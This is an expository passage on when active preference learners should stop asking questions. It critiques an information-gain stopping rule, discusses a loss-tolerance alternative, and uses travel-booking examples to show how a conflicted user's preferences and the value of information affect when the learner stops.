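Bıyık and colleagues give every question a cost and subtract it from the information gain. The robot stops when even the best available question has a negative score. They present this as the optimal rule, and their proof that no longer series of questions could do better runs as follows:

1. The total information from a series is the sum of what each reply adds to the earlier ones.
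2. On average, earlier replies can only reduce what a given later question adds.
3. So no question in the series can be expected to score higher than the best question does now. If that score is negative, so is the total.

The second step holds for information measured in bits but not for usefulness, and the two answers with a 40% error rate are a counterexample. If the same stopping rule used value instead of information gain, it would have stopped before the first of those answers.

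Even when gains are measured in bits, the proof covers only a series of questions fixed in advance, while an active learner can decide after each reply what to ask next and whether to continue. Suppose the learner is 90% sure that a person prefers A, 10% of replies are wrong, and questions must yield an average of 0.23 bits each to justify the effort. One question yields 0.21 bits, so under the rule the learner stops. But 18% of the time the reply would be "B", which would bring the learner back to even odds, and a second question would then yield 0.53 bits. A plan to ask once, and again only after a "B", yields 0.31 bits on average, more than the 0.27 needed to justify its average of 1.18 questions. The rule can therefore make the learner stop too early, because it leaves out the option of asking again after a surprising reply.

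It is also hard to set a penalty, in bits, for asking a question. In their main test, Bıyık and colleagues used a smaller penalty for questions in which one feature differed much more than the others, because people may find these easier to interpret. They simulated 100 users and set the penalty's general level so that the robot would stop once its learning had levelled off. With 100 new simulated users, the robot then stopped close to the best point. The penalty's level came from the shape of the learning curve, so it does not reflect the value of anyone's time.

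No fixed price could do so, because the same number of bits can be worth very different amounts. In the 60% example, an answer with a 10% error rate gives 0.51 bits and raises the learner's chance of choosing correctly by 0.3. The question is worth €1.80 if the wrong train would cost a traveller €6, but only three cents if it would cost ten cents. Ten seconds spent answering costs six cents for someone who values an hour at €21.50, so the learner should ask in the €6 case but not in the ten-cent case.

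Calvo Pascual and Mazurek let the user state how large a loss is acceptable, for example 5%, instead of using bits. After each answer, the learner calculates the probability that each other option is better than the current best by more than this margin. It stops when these probabilities add up to 10% or less, or when it reaches a maximum number of questions. The learner therefore doesn't keep asking questions to separate two nearly tied options, since either would be acceptable.

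In simulations with 11 or 15 options, stopping early saved between 11% and 36% of the questions allowed after an initial set. Between 28% and 70% of runs stopped because they met the criterion. At every noise level, the loss exceeded 5% in at most 9.5% of these runs. The guarantee depends on the learner's assumptions about noise. When the learner initially assumed that answers were more reliable, the share of these runs with a loss above 5% rose to over 17% at the highest noise level.

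### When the person remains undecided

Tolerating small losses works well when someone is indifferent. If a traveller says the 9:00 and 9:05 trains are equally good, the learner can book either one and ask nothing more. Conflict can produce the same estimates but have much larger consequences.

Ana, who values an hour at somewhere between €8 and €14, could fly instead of going overland, which would save 40 hours and cost €440 more. At €14 an hour the flight is better by €120, and at €8 it is worse by €120. Suppose she would settle on one of these figures if she thought about it, with equal probability. Suppose also that one of the two trains would turn out to suit her better by 50 cents:

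| Choice | Advantage of the first option | Average | Value of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 or 9:05 | +€0.50 or −€0.50 | €0 | €0.25 |
| Flying or overland | +€120 or −€120 | €0 | €60 |

A learner that keeps only the averages will treat both choices as unimportant ties. It also needs the range to detect that the second choice deserves more care. Average losses can mislead in the same way, as Flanigan and Si's simulations showed through the gap between average and worst-case regret.

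A person can feel conflicted about two options and lose nothing by choosing either. If Ana consistently values her time at €11 an hour and hesitates only because the sums are large, the flight and the overland trip are equally good for her. Indifference can still matter when a choice is repeated many times. A company that books 10,000 such train journeys a year could lose €5,000 by always picking the wrong departure, so it may be worth asking one question to settle the policy.

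Another question is worth asking if the answer could change the choice and the person is able to give one. Asking Ana "flight or overland?" again is unlikely to help. She might benefit more from facts she lacks, such as whether she could work on the ferry, or from a day to think. Viappiani and Boutilier note that people often construct some of their preferences while making a decision, and they see helping with this as an important role for recommender systems. But the value-of-information formula assumes that the answer reports a utility that already exists. If the question helps create the preference, its wording may influence the result, and that influence could be harmful even when the question's calculated value is high.

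Letting the person decide can be a mistake if they have a settled preference and the learner already knows it well. A learner that is 95% sure will be right more often if it acts on its own estimate than if it follows a single reply that has a 10% chance of being wrong. This argument fails when the person is conflicted, because there may be no true answer for the learner to be 95% sure of. In that case, Ana would settle the matter by deciding to fly, whereas a learner that booked the flight for her would only be guessing. But she may not want that responsibility, and handing her every hard choice would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

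The learner can also keep several options open. If a refundable flight costs €20 extra and Ana will know what she prefers before the deadline, the refund is worth up to €60 to her, so the learner should buy the refundable ticket. Paying €20 to keep both the 9:00 and the 9:05 available would be a waste. A shortlist also keeps options open, without a fee, and lets Ana choose when she is ready. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that a system that always shows good options can let the user decide when to stop. But a shortlist of a flight and an overland trip presents her with the same conflict again, so it helps only if she has gained time or information since the last question.

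Some decisions have to be made before anyone has a clear preference. For example, a donated kidney has to go to someone within hours, and the person choosing between two patients may still be undecided at the deadline. The hospital therefore has to agree in advance on a procedure that works without a preference, such as a lottery or a committee with the authority to choose.
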